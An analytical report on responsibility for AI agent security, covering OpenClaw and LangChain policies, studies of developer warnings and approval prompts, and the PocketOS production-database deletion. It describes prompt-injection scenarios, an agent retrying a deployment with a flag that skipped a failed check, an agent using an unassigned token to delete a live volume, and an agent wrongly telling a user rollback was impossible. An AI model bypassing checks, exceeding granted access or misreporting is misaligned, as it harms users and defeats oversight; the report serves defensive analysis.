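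OpenClaw's *Security* describes the current defaults. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. Most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignore the message. A built-in audit command finds risky settings and can repair some of them. The official container images deliberately accept outside connections by default, and OpenClaw tells users to protect them with a login. A safe default would be especially useful for containers on rented servers, because they are more likely than laptops to be reachable from the internet.

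None of these changes comes with a published before-and-after count of exposed machines or stolen passwords. Pairing codes and local access should prevent strangers from reaching the agent directly, but they will not stop an instruction hidden in an email that the owner asks the agent to read.

### Microsoft's notice about third-party servers

Microsoft took a similar position when it released its Agent Framework, a development kit, in October 2025. In a notice with the code, it told developers that using the framework with third-party servers or agents was "at your own risk". It advised them to review the data they shared with those parties and made them responsible for managing whether that data left their organisation's compliance and geographic boundaries on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

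The notice is more about where data goes than what an agent might do, and it does not determine which bug reports Microsoft accepts. It is also easier to justify than OpenClaw's position on skills, since Microsoft does not choose the servers a developer connects. The property firm's contractor could act on it by checking where the mailbox connector's author stores tenants' emails. But Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world, so a shortage of labour cannot be the only reason maintainers leave third-party code to developers.

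### Volunteer labour and foreseeable misuse

OpenClaw's maintainers can point out that they had few resources when the project became popular. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that by August 2026 about 388,000 GitHub users had starred it, and that the maintainers had received thousands of proposed changes and problem reports. Some contributors used automated systems to submit hundreds at once. In the early-2026 policy, the maintainers called OpenClaw "a labor of love" with no budget for bounties. To filter out automated reports, they also required anyone reporting a vulnerability to propose a fix. A scope rule saves volunteers from arguing the same point hundreds of times, though requiring a fix may also deter people who can demonstrate a vulnerability but don't know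 how to repair it.

This argument is stronger for answering reports than for choosing defaults, because investigating a thousand reports takes many hours, whereas changing one default can protect every new user. The argument has also weakened now that the project has a foundation with its own technical staff. It hardly applies to LangChain's main libraries, which belong to a company with a commercial product. LangChain's draft reward scale from early 2026 set $5,000 to more than $10,000 for a critical flaw in LangSmith and $2,000 to $4,000 for one in the open-source code. LangSmith has paying customers to protect, but a flaw in the free code may affect many more applications. European product liability law also treats open-source software differently depending on whether someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

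LangChain's maintainers have a better argument for limiting their responsibility because its uses vary so much. They cannot know whether a developer will connect the requests tool to a public chatbot or to a test program that nobody else can reach, and a restriction that suits the chatbot may ruin the test. OpenClaw's maintainers know much more about how their agent will be used, because they decide which channels it supports, whether it asks before running a command, and what a new user sees first. A user may still do something unusual with OpenClaw, but the maintainers designed its ordinary use.

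Both projects also need powerful functions. An agent that cannot run commands or send messages cannot do much of what people install OpenClaw for. GitHub reports that users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, and Steinberger described how hard it is to find a default that is both convenient and safe. The complaints are evidence that the restrictions took away something users valued, but they don't show how much the restrictions helped, because a user protected from a theft would have had nothing to report.

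Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, blames OpenClaw's architecture in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. It argues that OpenClaw gives its agent too much freedom to act and lets outside content influence the agent's plans without any policy in between. It links this to the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. A LangChain developer may or may not combine the three in one agent, but a typical OpenClaw installation has all of them because the product's purpose requires them.

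Popularity adds to the maintainers' responsibility. With only a handful of expert users, OpenClaw's maintainers could have treated a public gateway as one person's mistake. Once Censys had counted more than 20,000 public gateways, they could predict that many new users would expose theirs too, just as Snowflake could see that many customers had left multi-factor authentication off. The maintainers did not need to know who those users were to change the setup instructions, the container default or the warning that appears when someone opens the gateway to the internet.

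OpenClaw's scope rule for prompt injection helps maintainers find holes in existing protections, but it works badly for finding places where a protection should exist. A report qualifies only if the attack got past a login, a sandbox or a rule about what the agent may do. Suppose an owner keeps the standard settings and asks the agent to summarise an email, and a hidden line in the email makes it run a command that copies private files to a stranger. A report of this attack would not qualify because the owner was properly logged in, the sandbox was off, and the standard settings let the agent run the command without approval. If the owner had enabled a sandbox and the same attack had got past it, the maintainers would have accepted the report.

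OpenClaw's threat model covers prompt injection and permissive settings, and its maintainers sometimes strengthen the software in response to reports that they do not count as vulnerabilities. But a report closed as "no-action" usually produces no public advisory, so users and researchers cannot see how often the same default has led to harm. OpenClaw already publishes its reasons for closing reports, and it could also publish the number of closed reports about each default. If hundreds of people had reported the same command running without approval, the maintainers would have good evidence for changing that default, even if every report was out of scope.

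## Experiments on whether warnings change what developers do

LangChain documented the danger of its requests tools before it added a switch, and Anthropic responded to OX Security's report about MCP by revising its guidance. Maintainers who respond this way assume that developers will act on a risk once they know about it. Researchers have tested that assumption mostly with cryptography libraries, which developers use to encrypt data. Newer research covers agents, but much of it concerns their users rather than the developers who build them.

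Maintainers have four main ways of informing people about a danger:

| Notice | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the documentation | A page explaining that a tool can reach internal addresses | Find the page, read that sentence and remember it while writing the code |
| A message shown while coding | A warning in the console about an unsafe line | Notice it and change code that already works |
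| An opt-in switch | LangChain's `allow_dangerous_requests` | Understand the risk before setting the parameter that makes the error disappear |
| A prompt at run time | An agent asking whether it may run a command | Judge one action in the middle of other work, often without having built the agent |

### Documentation and Stack Overflow

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with 54 people who could write Android apps, most of them students. It was first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, such as storing a user's password on the phone. Each task could be solved securely or insecurely, and the instructions did not mention security.

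The researchers restricted one group to Android's official documentation, another to two books, and a third to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The remaining participants could use any source. The researchers had checked that each restricted group's material contained a secure solution.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
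| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Any source | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |

Of the working solutions, 86% of those written with the official documentation were secure, compared with 51% of those written with Stack Overflow. But the documentation group solved only 40% of its tasks, while the Stack Overflow group solved 67%. Those percentages imply about 52 attempts in each group, so both groups produced secure, working code equally often. The documentation group produced far fewer insecure programs, perhaps partly because some participants who would have written insecure code ran out of time.

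Developers facing a deadline can turn to sources other than the official documentation. Participants who were free to choose their sources opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but often copied code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. The 14 current or recent professionals finished slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their solutions were no more secure.

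The experiment compared sources of information rather than pages with and without a warning. Its results support putting secure, working examples in the documentation, where a hurried developer can copy them. They give less reason to expect that integrators will find a one-sentence warning there, because the documentation group had no other source to consult.

### Warnings inside a cryptography library

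In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues tested a warning that developers did not have to look for. They modified PyCrypto, a popular Python library, to print the warning when a program used certain weak methods. The warning identified the line of code, explained the consequence, offered secure replacement code and included a way to turn the warning off.

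The researchers randomly assigned developers to the original or the modified library and asked them to complete two short tasks, without telling them about the modification. They analysed the results of 53 participants, who averaged almost 16 years of development experience.

The main finding of one experiment is that 73% of developers who received security advice fixed their code. This figure is based on 11 warnings, eight of which led developers to secure the code. Developers in the control group saw no warnings and secured only one of the 22 pieces of code that would have triggered them. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but with only 11 warnings, one different outcome would change the 73% by nine percentage points.

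The modified library showed a warning in only half of the 22 insecure cases in its group, because the researchers had not written warnings for every unsafe choice. Of the seven developers warned during the encryption task, one tried to suppress the message and another ignored it. Two of those who changed their code seemed to have trouble adapting the suggested replacement.

*A Stitch in Time*, by Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues, tested FixDroid, an add-on for Android's programming environment that highlights insecure code and offers a quick fix. Gorski and colleagues report that its users wrote significantly more secure code than developers without it, which is a second positive result for this kind of notice. Better wording might improve the results further, since *Listen to Developers* (2020) points out that earlier designs relied on research about end users and on security experts' opinions,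 and didn't consider developers' own views.

PyCrypto's warning was never a false alarm, because its weak methods are weak in every program, and the library could offer a better method in their place. Agent frameworks differ on both points. MCP's kits cannot detect who wrote a startup command, so a warning at every STDIO launch would usually appear when nothing was wrong, and no single replacement, such as a fixed list of commands, would suit every application.

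Gorski's participants were also seeing the warning for the first time, in a short exercise. The researchers left it to later work to find out whether developers would stop paying attention to the warning after seeing it every day.

### Safer libraries and alarming names

A maintainer can also change the design so that developers have fewer dangerous choices to make. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues gave each of 256 Python developers one of five cryptography libraries, three of which were promoted as easy to use. The instructions described an app for people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places, so participants had more reason to think about security than those in the Android experiment.

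The researchers compared each library with PyCrypto on the odds of a secure solution, meaning the ratio of secure solutions to insecure ones. For encryption with one shared key, the odds were about 25 times as high with Keyczar, 19 times with cryptography.io and 11 times with PyNaCl. These estimates are imprecise, and Keyczar's could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 95. Keyczar was so hard to use that the odds of a working solution were a tenth of PyCrypto's. A restrictive library with poor documentation may therefore lead developers to choose a less secure one.

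Across all five libraries, participants wrongly believed their code was secure in 78 of 396 working solutions (about 20%), a mistake that gives developers no reason to look for a warning.

The results for cryptography.io also bear on opt-in switches. The library has a simple layer called "recipes" and a low-level one called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. Developers could use recipes for tasks with one shared key, but needed hazmat for tasks with a public and a private key. The library's advantage over PyCrypto was 19 times in the shared-key tasks but only roughly one and a half times in the others. Acar and colleagues suspect that the need to use hazmat was the reason. They did not test the name, so a neutral one might have led to even worse results. But developers could not learn from the alarming name how to use the layer safely, and an integrator who needs LangChain's requests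 tool likewise does not learn how to use it safely by setting the switch.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides evidence from everyday use because its users can turn off permission prompts with a parameter called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This is a share of sessions, not users, and some of those users may have isolated the agent from anything valuable. The figure doesn't show how many people the word "dangerously" deterred, but it does show that many proceeded despite it.

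An opt-in switch for a risky feature also protects everyone who leaves it off. The code provides this protection whether or not developers notice a warning, so it doesn't need to be shown by experiment. Acar and colleagues cite Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, who compared two web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks. Automatic protections improved security, but developers readily forgot or neglected protections they had to add by hand. Two applications are a small sample, but the result supports changing a default, as AWS did with its storage buckets, over explaining to each customer how to change it.

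### Prompts that users approve

Reports about agents often cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which states that users "accept" 93% of manual prompts but gives neither the number of prompts nor the period. The rate doesn't show how many prompts users accepted without reading. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%, again without giving the number of prompts. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the difference is poor evidence of a trend.

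A careful user can have a high approval rate. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, an attentive user should approve those 97. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

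The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. Low stakes don't explain as easily why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. Habituation, which Gorski's experiment did not test, is a likely reason, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

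Users may review some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected some plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan also gives them more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

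Even a short command can be hard to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. The paper analysed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information; some reports fell into both groups. These counts do not show how common such problems are across all agent sessions.

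Knowing about the risks also doesn't seem to be enough to change what developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with actions.

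Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably does not make anyone careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the result. The survey relied on self-reports and a non-representative sample, but it does not support the idea that better-informed developers will check each prompt more closely.

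The property firm's contractor could require an employee to approve every email before the agent sends it, which would follow MCP's recommendation that a person be able to refuse. But by the fiftieth prompt of the day, the employee may well approve the email to the thief. If prompts appeared only for addresses the firm had never used, they would be rarer and easier to judge.

### Developer errors in MCP servers

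Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested what happens when the developer of an MCP server makes common mistakes. They built flawed servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, covering six errors:

- putting rules such as "always send to this address" in a tool's description;
- accepting any value for a sensitive field, such as an email's recipient;
- passing one tool's output to another without checking it;
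- letting text from an image control a later tool call;
- keeping no useful record of risky actions;
- relying on the agent to restrict itself, with no check on the server.

Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. The runs used four older OpenAI models and servers with deliberate flaws, so the rate is not an estimate of how many published servers are vulnerable or how often attacks would succeed against current models.

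Repairs averaging 27 added lines per server reduced the number of problems reported by an automated code check from 29 to zero. In small follow-up tests, the attack success rate fell from 33% to zero for the email server and from 75% to 50% for the cryptocurrency server, but rose from 8% to 25% for the document server. A developer can therefore fix every error a checker reports and still have a vulnerable agent.

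Hao and Tan also tried a checker that worked from a structured description of each server's tools and safeguards. It found all 12 of the errors it was meant to detect but raised nine false alarms. If a framework showed developers these findings as messages, nine of the 21 would be wrong, and developers might soon learn to dismiss the messages. PyCrypto's warnings, by contrast, had no false alarms.

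No human developers took part, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would have prevented the errors. OX Security's disclosures do not show this either, because they give no error rate for published servers as a whole. Researchers could compare such rates before and after a maintainer adds a warning, if they draw both samples the same way. For now, maintainers have reason to include address lists, input checks and logging in the templates developers start from, because the repairs are short.

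### When a coding assistant reads the warning

An AI agent may now read a message before the developer does. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. Suppose the property firm's contractor asks a coding assistant to add LangChain's requests tool. The program stops with an error that includes the name of the switch. The assistant can add `allow_dangerous_requests=True`, run the program again and report that it works, so the contractor may never see the explanation of the danger.

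Anthropic describes a similar case in which an agent tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and retried with a parameter that skipped the check. The example is adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. Anthropic does not report how often agents did this, so the case shows that an assistant can use such a parameter without being asked, but not that it usually will.

Models may also read warnings better than people do in some respects. A coding assistant can read a long error message in full each time, and the block rate of Anthropic's automated check did not fall as sessions grew longer. However, that check only judges proposed actions, while a coding assistant also has a task to finish. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

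When a scan finds suspicious instructions in a web page or a tool's output, Anthropic's auto mode adds a warning before Claude reads the material. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without those safeguards, so the warning's contribution can barely be measured. The evaluation also involved hostile text, not a maintainer's note about a dangerous function.

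Human review may catch a switch that an assistant has set, but not reliably. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers inspected the changes line by line in a comparison view called a diff. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. An alarming parameter name helps here because the contractor can search for the word "dangerous" or have an automated check reject any change that contains it.

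A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could give several assistants the same integration task with different versions of a kit: one with a note in the documentation, one with a switch, and one whose error message also contains a safer alternative. They could then count how often each assistant set the switch, added a protection such as a proxy, and told the developer what it had done. They would need to repeat the test with new models, since an assistant's behaviour may change with an update.

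### What maintainers can infer

The evidence is strongest for messages shown to developers as they code. Two experiments found that these messages helped, but both involved mistakes that software could recognise and repair. Moderate evidence suggests that the documentation developers consult affects the code they write, but there is little reason to expect them to find a warning in it on their own. The evidence on opt-in switches is indirect. They protect people who never need the dangerous function, but their effect on people who do need it is uncertain. Run-time prompts have the most evidence from agents themselves, and most of it is discouraging, though the largest experiment comes from a company with a stake in the result.

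The findings about cryptography libraries do not settle how well warnings work in agent frameworks, because a weak cipher is a mistake in any program, while a tool that sends email may be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another. A warning is most useful for preventing harm when the maintainer cannot choose a safe setting for the integrator. Where a safe default would suit most programs, as LangChain found with its loading functions, the experiments give maintainers little reason to rely on a warning instead. Whether a warning satisfies a legal duty is a separate question.

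## A production database deleted by a coding agent

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The database was hosted by Railway, and the agent deleted its volume, the disk space that held its files. Under "Caveats", at the bottom of Railway's *Backups* page, is the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." It had been there for at least two months before the deletion. No attacker or hidden instruction was involved. Most of the public detail comes from PocketOS's founder and from Railway, and each had a reason to blame the other.

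### From a test environment to a missing database

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gives his account of the incident. PocketOS was using Anysphere's code editor, Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found a credential that did not match. It looked for another and found a token for Railway's API (the interface through which programs send Railway commands) in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

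On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who came to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. He had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable.

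Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper recovered it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, but he counted from when his team connected with Crane. Crane had already quoted a reply from Cooper in Saturday's post, so it is unclear why the restoration had to wait until Sunday.

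News reports, including *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026), describe an outage of 30 hours or more, but Crane's post gives that figure as the time since the deletion. By then PocketOS was running again on old data, though its recent records were still missing.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and he calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope, the whole account. He concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access.

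Both are partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, a customer can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment in one project. Neither limit restricts what the token can do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one limited to production, where a firm's public domains normally are, might not have.

Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane believed the recent ones had been deleted with the volume, as anyone who had read Railway's caveat would. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He does not specify which kind Railway used for the recovery. The caveat therefore made the loss look more final than it was, but PocketOS could not have known that. Railway still tells customers in a later guide, *Back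 Up and Restore Postgres*, that only their own offsite copies survive the deletion of a volume, so they would be unwise to count on a similar recovery.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" against commands that could destroy a production environment. The largest gap in Crane's account is that it does not mention whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval. If it had, PocketOS gave up a safeguard. If Cursor was supposed to ask for approval and did not, Anysphere's product failed. An employee may also have approved the command without understanding it. Neither Anysphere nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported the recovery.

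### One change by each party

Each of the four parties could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

| Party | One change | What it would have cost | Had it warned of the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model provider) | Train the model to ask before using a credential that nobody gave it for the task | Training work and more interruptions, with no guarantee of success | Yes, in a technical document about the model |
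| Anysphere (maker of the coding tool) | Block requests to outside services until the user approves each service | Some engineering and more prompts | Partly: it recommended human approval but also advertised guardrails |
| Railway (hosting firm) | Delay deletions through the API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did | Modest engineering and two more days of storage | Yes, in its documentation, but not where Crane created the token |
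| PocketOS (customer) | Copy the database every day to storage at another company | Probably a few dollars a month, plus the work of setting it up | Apparently not: Crane describes the people affected as having had no idea |

Railway's change is the most dependable of the four. With it, Crane could have cancelled the deletion, whichever model or coding tool had caused it, although the agent could still have sent the request. Abdelwahab's defence is that the API had always carried out any request with a valid token, and that customers' automated deployment scripts relied on this. But few of those scripts can have needed deletions to be permanent immediately, and Railway made the change within days.

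PocketOS could also have protected itself cheaply by storing daily copies of its database. Railway's guide puts storage at $0.015 per gigabyte per month. Assuming a compressed copy took up 10 gigabytes, keeping the last 14 would cost $2.10 a month, plus traffic charges. PocketOS would then have lost at most a day of bookings. Storing the copies with another company is safer, because an account-wide token gives access to everything the customer has at Railway.

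Well before the incident, another Railway customer, tlonny, raised the danger of accidentally wiping a production volume and losing its backups too, in a thread on the company's forum titled *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The advice there was to keep a copy elsewhere. Customers who read the thread could have followed that advice, and Railway could have treated the thread as a request for a safer product. Under the cheapest-cost-avoider test, the case against Railway is somewhat stronger, because it could make one change for everybody, while each customer had to arrange separate copies.

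Railway's warning about the token was also easy to overlook. Before the incident, Railway told customers in *Use the Public API* that a personal token "will have access to all your resources" and that they should not share it. Crane did not knowingly share the token, but he left it in a file on a machine where an agent could read files, a situation the warning was not written for.

Anthropic had warned of something much closer to what happened. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report it published with the model in February 2026, describes internal use in which the model found and used access tokens that nobody had given it for the task. Anysphere's engineers could be expected to read such a document and design around the behavior it describes, but that is probably too much to expect of the founder of a small rental software firm.

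An ordinary approval prompt in Cursor might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not show that it held production data. Blocking unapproved services would not depend on anyone recognising the volume. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Anysphere therefore knew that Cursor's limits on the agent could fail.

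### Replit's deletion in July 2025

Nine months earlier, a similar failure had occurred at Replit, which supplied both the agent and the hosting. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies.

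Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on X. He wrote that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. He also promised Lemkin a refund.

Having one supplier made it clearer who had to fix the product. Replit decided what its agent could reach, so Masad could not blame another vendor or a token that Lemkin had left accessible. Railway, by contrast, could blame the PocketOS deletion on a "rogue customer AI", as Cooper did to ABC News. It was much less clear who should bear a customer's losses, and refunding fees does not settle that question.

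Both companies announced changes within days, so neither was obviously faster to make repairs. In both cases, the customer believed for a time that recoverable data was gone. Crane could not see his backups in the dashboard. Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it. The main difference was that Replit could change the agent and the database together, while Railway could only make its own service safer against whatever agents its customers used.

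When one company builds every safeguard, a single wrong assumption about what the agent can reach may defeat them all. Separate suppliers reduce that risk, although the PocketOS case doesn't show this because Railway's delay did not yet cover the API. If it had, the delay would have caught a mistake that Cursor let through.

### What the later fixes are evidence of

Railway announced the new delay on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), under the line "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". (Curl is the program the agent used to send its request.) Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. Two weeks later it released point-in-time recovery, which lets a customer restore a database to its state at a chosen moment if the customer has switched the feature on beforehand.

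Railway did less about tokens, changing its guidance but not their permissions. It now advises developers to ["Choose the narrowest token"] that will do the job, yet in December 2026 an account token could still perform any action its owner could. The 48-hour grace period is also limited. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), a forum thread from May, a customer had accidentally replaced a database volume, and the reply said the grace period applies to deleted volumes, not wiped ones.

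These changes are good evidence that Railway could act without great expense, but poor evidence that it had been at fault. A company learns from an accident, and a precaution that looked unnecessary on 23 April may look obvious on 25 April. The users of Railway's API were also changing. Abdelwahab writes that Railway had built it for engineers, who know why they are running a command, and that many customers now arrive through an agent. A company may also change a product that was already reasonable to reassure customers after a post like Crane's, which had 6.8 million views. Treating every repair as an admission of fault would also give companies a reason to delay repairs.

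American federal courts make nearly the same distinction. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. If the other side disputes whether a precaution was feasible or who had control, a court may admit the measure as evidence on that point.

The stronger case against Railway rests on what it knew beforehand. Its dashboard already had the 48-hour delay, so someone at the company had thought instant deletion too dangerous for dashboard users. Railway had also documented the weakness in its backups. Cooper said that the improvements were in development before the incident, which shows that Railway was working on the problem but also that it knew about it. Guardrails, a product released on 3 April, had two policies, which restricted public web addresses and network connections and would not have stopped the deletion.

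Anysphere's and Anthropic's silence proves just as little about who was at fault. If a fix were a sign of fault, a company that changed nothing would look innocent. Crane's statements that week were mostly about improving Railway's tools, and he told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day. He did not announce a new way of storing PocketOS's tokens.

Railway's fix protects only its own customers. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that, in another incident, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent that had access to a production server.

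### Instructions that the agent did not follow

Crane's post became famous for what he called a written confession. He asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, objects that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard, and accuses Crane of shifting the blame for PocketOS's own decisions. The comparison is too strong, since the reply fits the known facts. But the model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that invited an apology. A log of the agent's steps would be far better evidence of what led to the deletion request.

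The reply also quotes a rule that forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. A request to a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule does not strictly cover what the agent did, which shows how easily a written rule can miss an important case. The agent had still done something that nobody asked for, and Crane writes that PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project.

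If the agent did break a clear instruction, that could count against Anthropic, whose model was unreliable, against Anysphere, which advertised guardrails, or against PocketOS, which relied on a written instruction to protect its only current copy of the data. The safeguards were supposed to contain disobedience, so the fact that the agent disobeyed doesn't show who should have supplied them. Crane reaches much the same conclusion when he writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which applies to his own project rules as much as to Cursor's.

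Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. According to Crane, PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but never decided to give the agent that access. That is perhaps a more forgivable mistake, although the same precautions would have dealt with both.

Public records of the incident emphasize the agent's role. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS as the deployer, but includes Railway's API only among the systems involved. A count of incidents by company based on these entries could therefore miss Railway, which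 had the most dependable way to limit the loss.

An agent cannot compensate anyone. The rental companies had not chosen Cursor or Railway, but they spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but the law often makes it hard for a business to recover purely financial losses from a software maker.

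## Responsibility matrices from industry groups

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane and Railway disagreed about which of them should have prevented it. Several industry groups want suppliers and customers to settle such questions in advance with a table that assigns each task to a party. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of technology companies under the standards body OASIS, has published one of the most complete attempts, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Its board approved the framework on 26 May 2026, and CoSAI (2026) announced it two days later.

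### Five layers and eight roles

The framework divides an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles. Each role belongs to one layer, except the framework provider, which belongs to two.

| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the property firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules, legal compliance and everyday use | System users, governance staff | The firm's employees and managers |
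| Information | Data and who may use it | Data providers | Whoever supplies the tenant records |
| Application | The program built around the model | Application developers, framework providers | The contractor and the kit's maintainer |
| Platform | The machines and services that run models and agents | Platform providers, model-serving providers, framework providers | The cloud company and the kit's maintainer |
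| Model provider | Training and supplying the model | Model providers | The AI company |

Its central rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party". The tables also mark some parties as "responsible", which in this kind of chart normally means they do the work, while the accountable party answers for it. The framework leaves liability and penalties to the law, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to write remedies into their contracts with suppliers.

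One version of the rule applies to each "component" and another to each "activity". The tenant database is a component, while keeping bank details private is an activity that also involves the model, the email tool and the staff. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) recommends dividing activities finely enough that each has one owner. For instance, one company may be responsible for keeping the application online and another for keeping the model available, even if users notice only a single outage. A company can nearly always satisfy the rule this way, but the more finely it divides the work, the more likely a problem is to have no owner.

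### A chatbot that leaks personal data

The coalition's main example is a customer chatbot with access to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails and extract personal data. Four parties then have something to answer for:

- the model provider, for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses;
- the platform provider, for isolating customers from each other so that the damage does not spread;
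- the application developer, for guardrails, input checks and limits on the data the chatbot can reach;
- the deploying organisation, for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may use and having a plan for incidents.

Suppose the property firm's contractor builds a chatbot for tenants and lets it search the whole database because that is easier than restricting it. The firm has never marked the bank details as sensitive. The model provider has documented that the model is susceptible to prompt injection, and the platform keeps the attacker away from other customers. Under the framework, the contractor has to restrict the searches and the firm has to classify its data. Both can start immediately, without first agreeing on who was more to blame. The model provider is still accountable for the model's susceptibility, but it can only document and reduce it, because nobody knows how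 to eliminate prompt injection.

The assignments are less clear for the guardrail. In the example, the application developer is responsible for guardrails. One of the appendix's tables makes the developer accountable for "application safety systems", but another makes the model provider accountable for content filtering. If the failed guardrail was a content filter, the contractor and the model provider could each cite the other's row to argue that the other was accountable.

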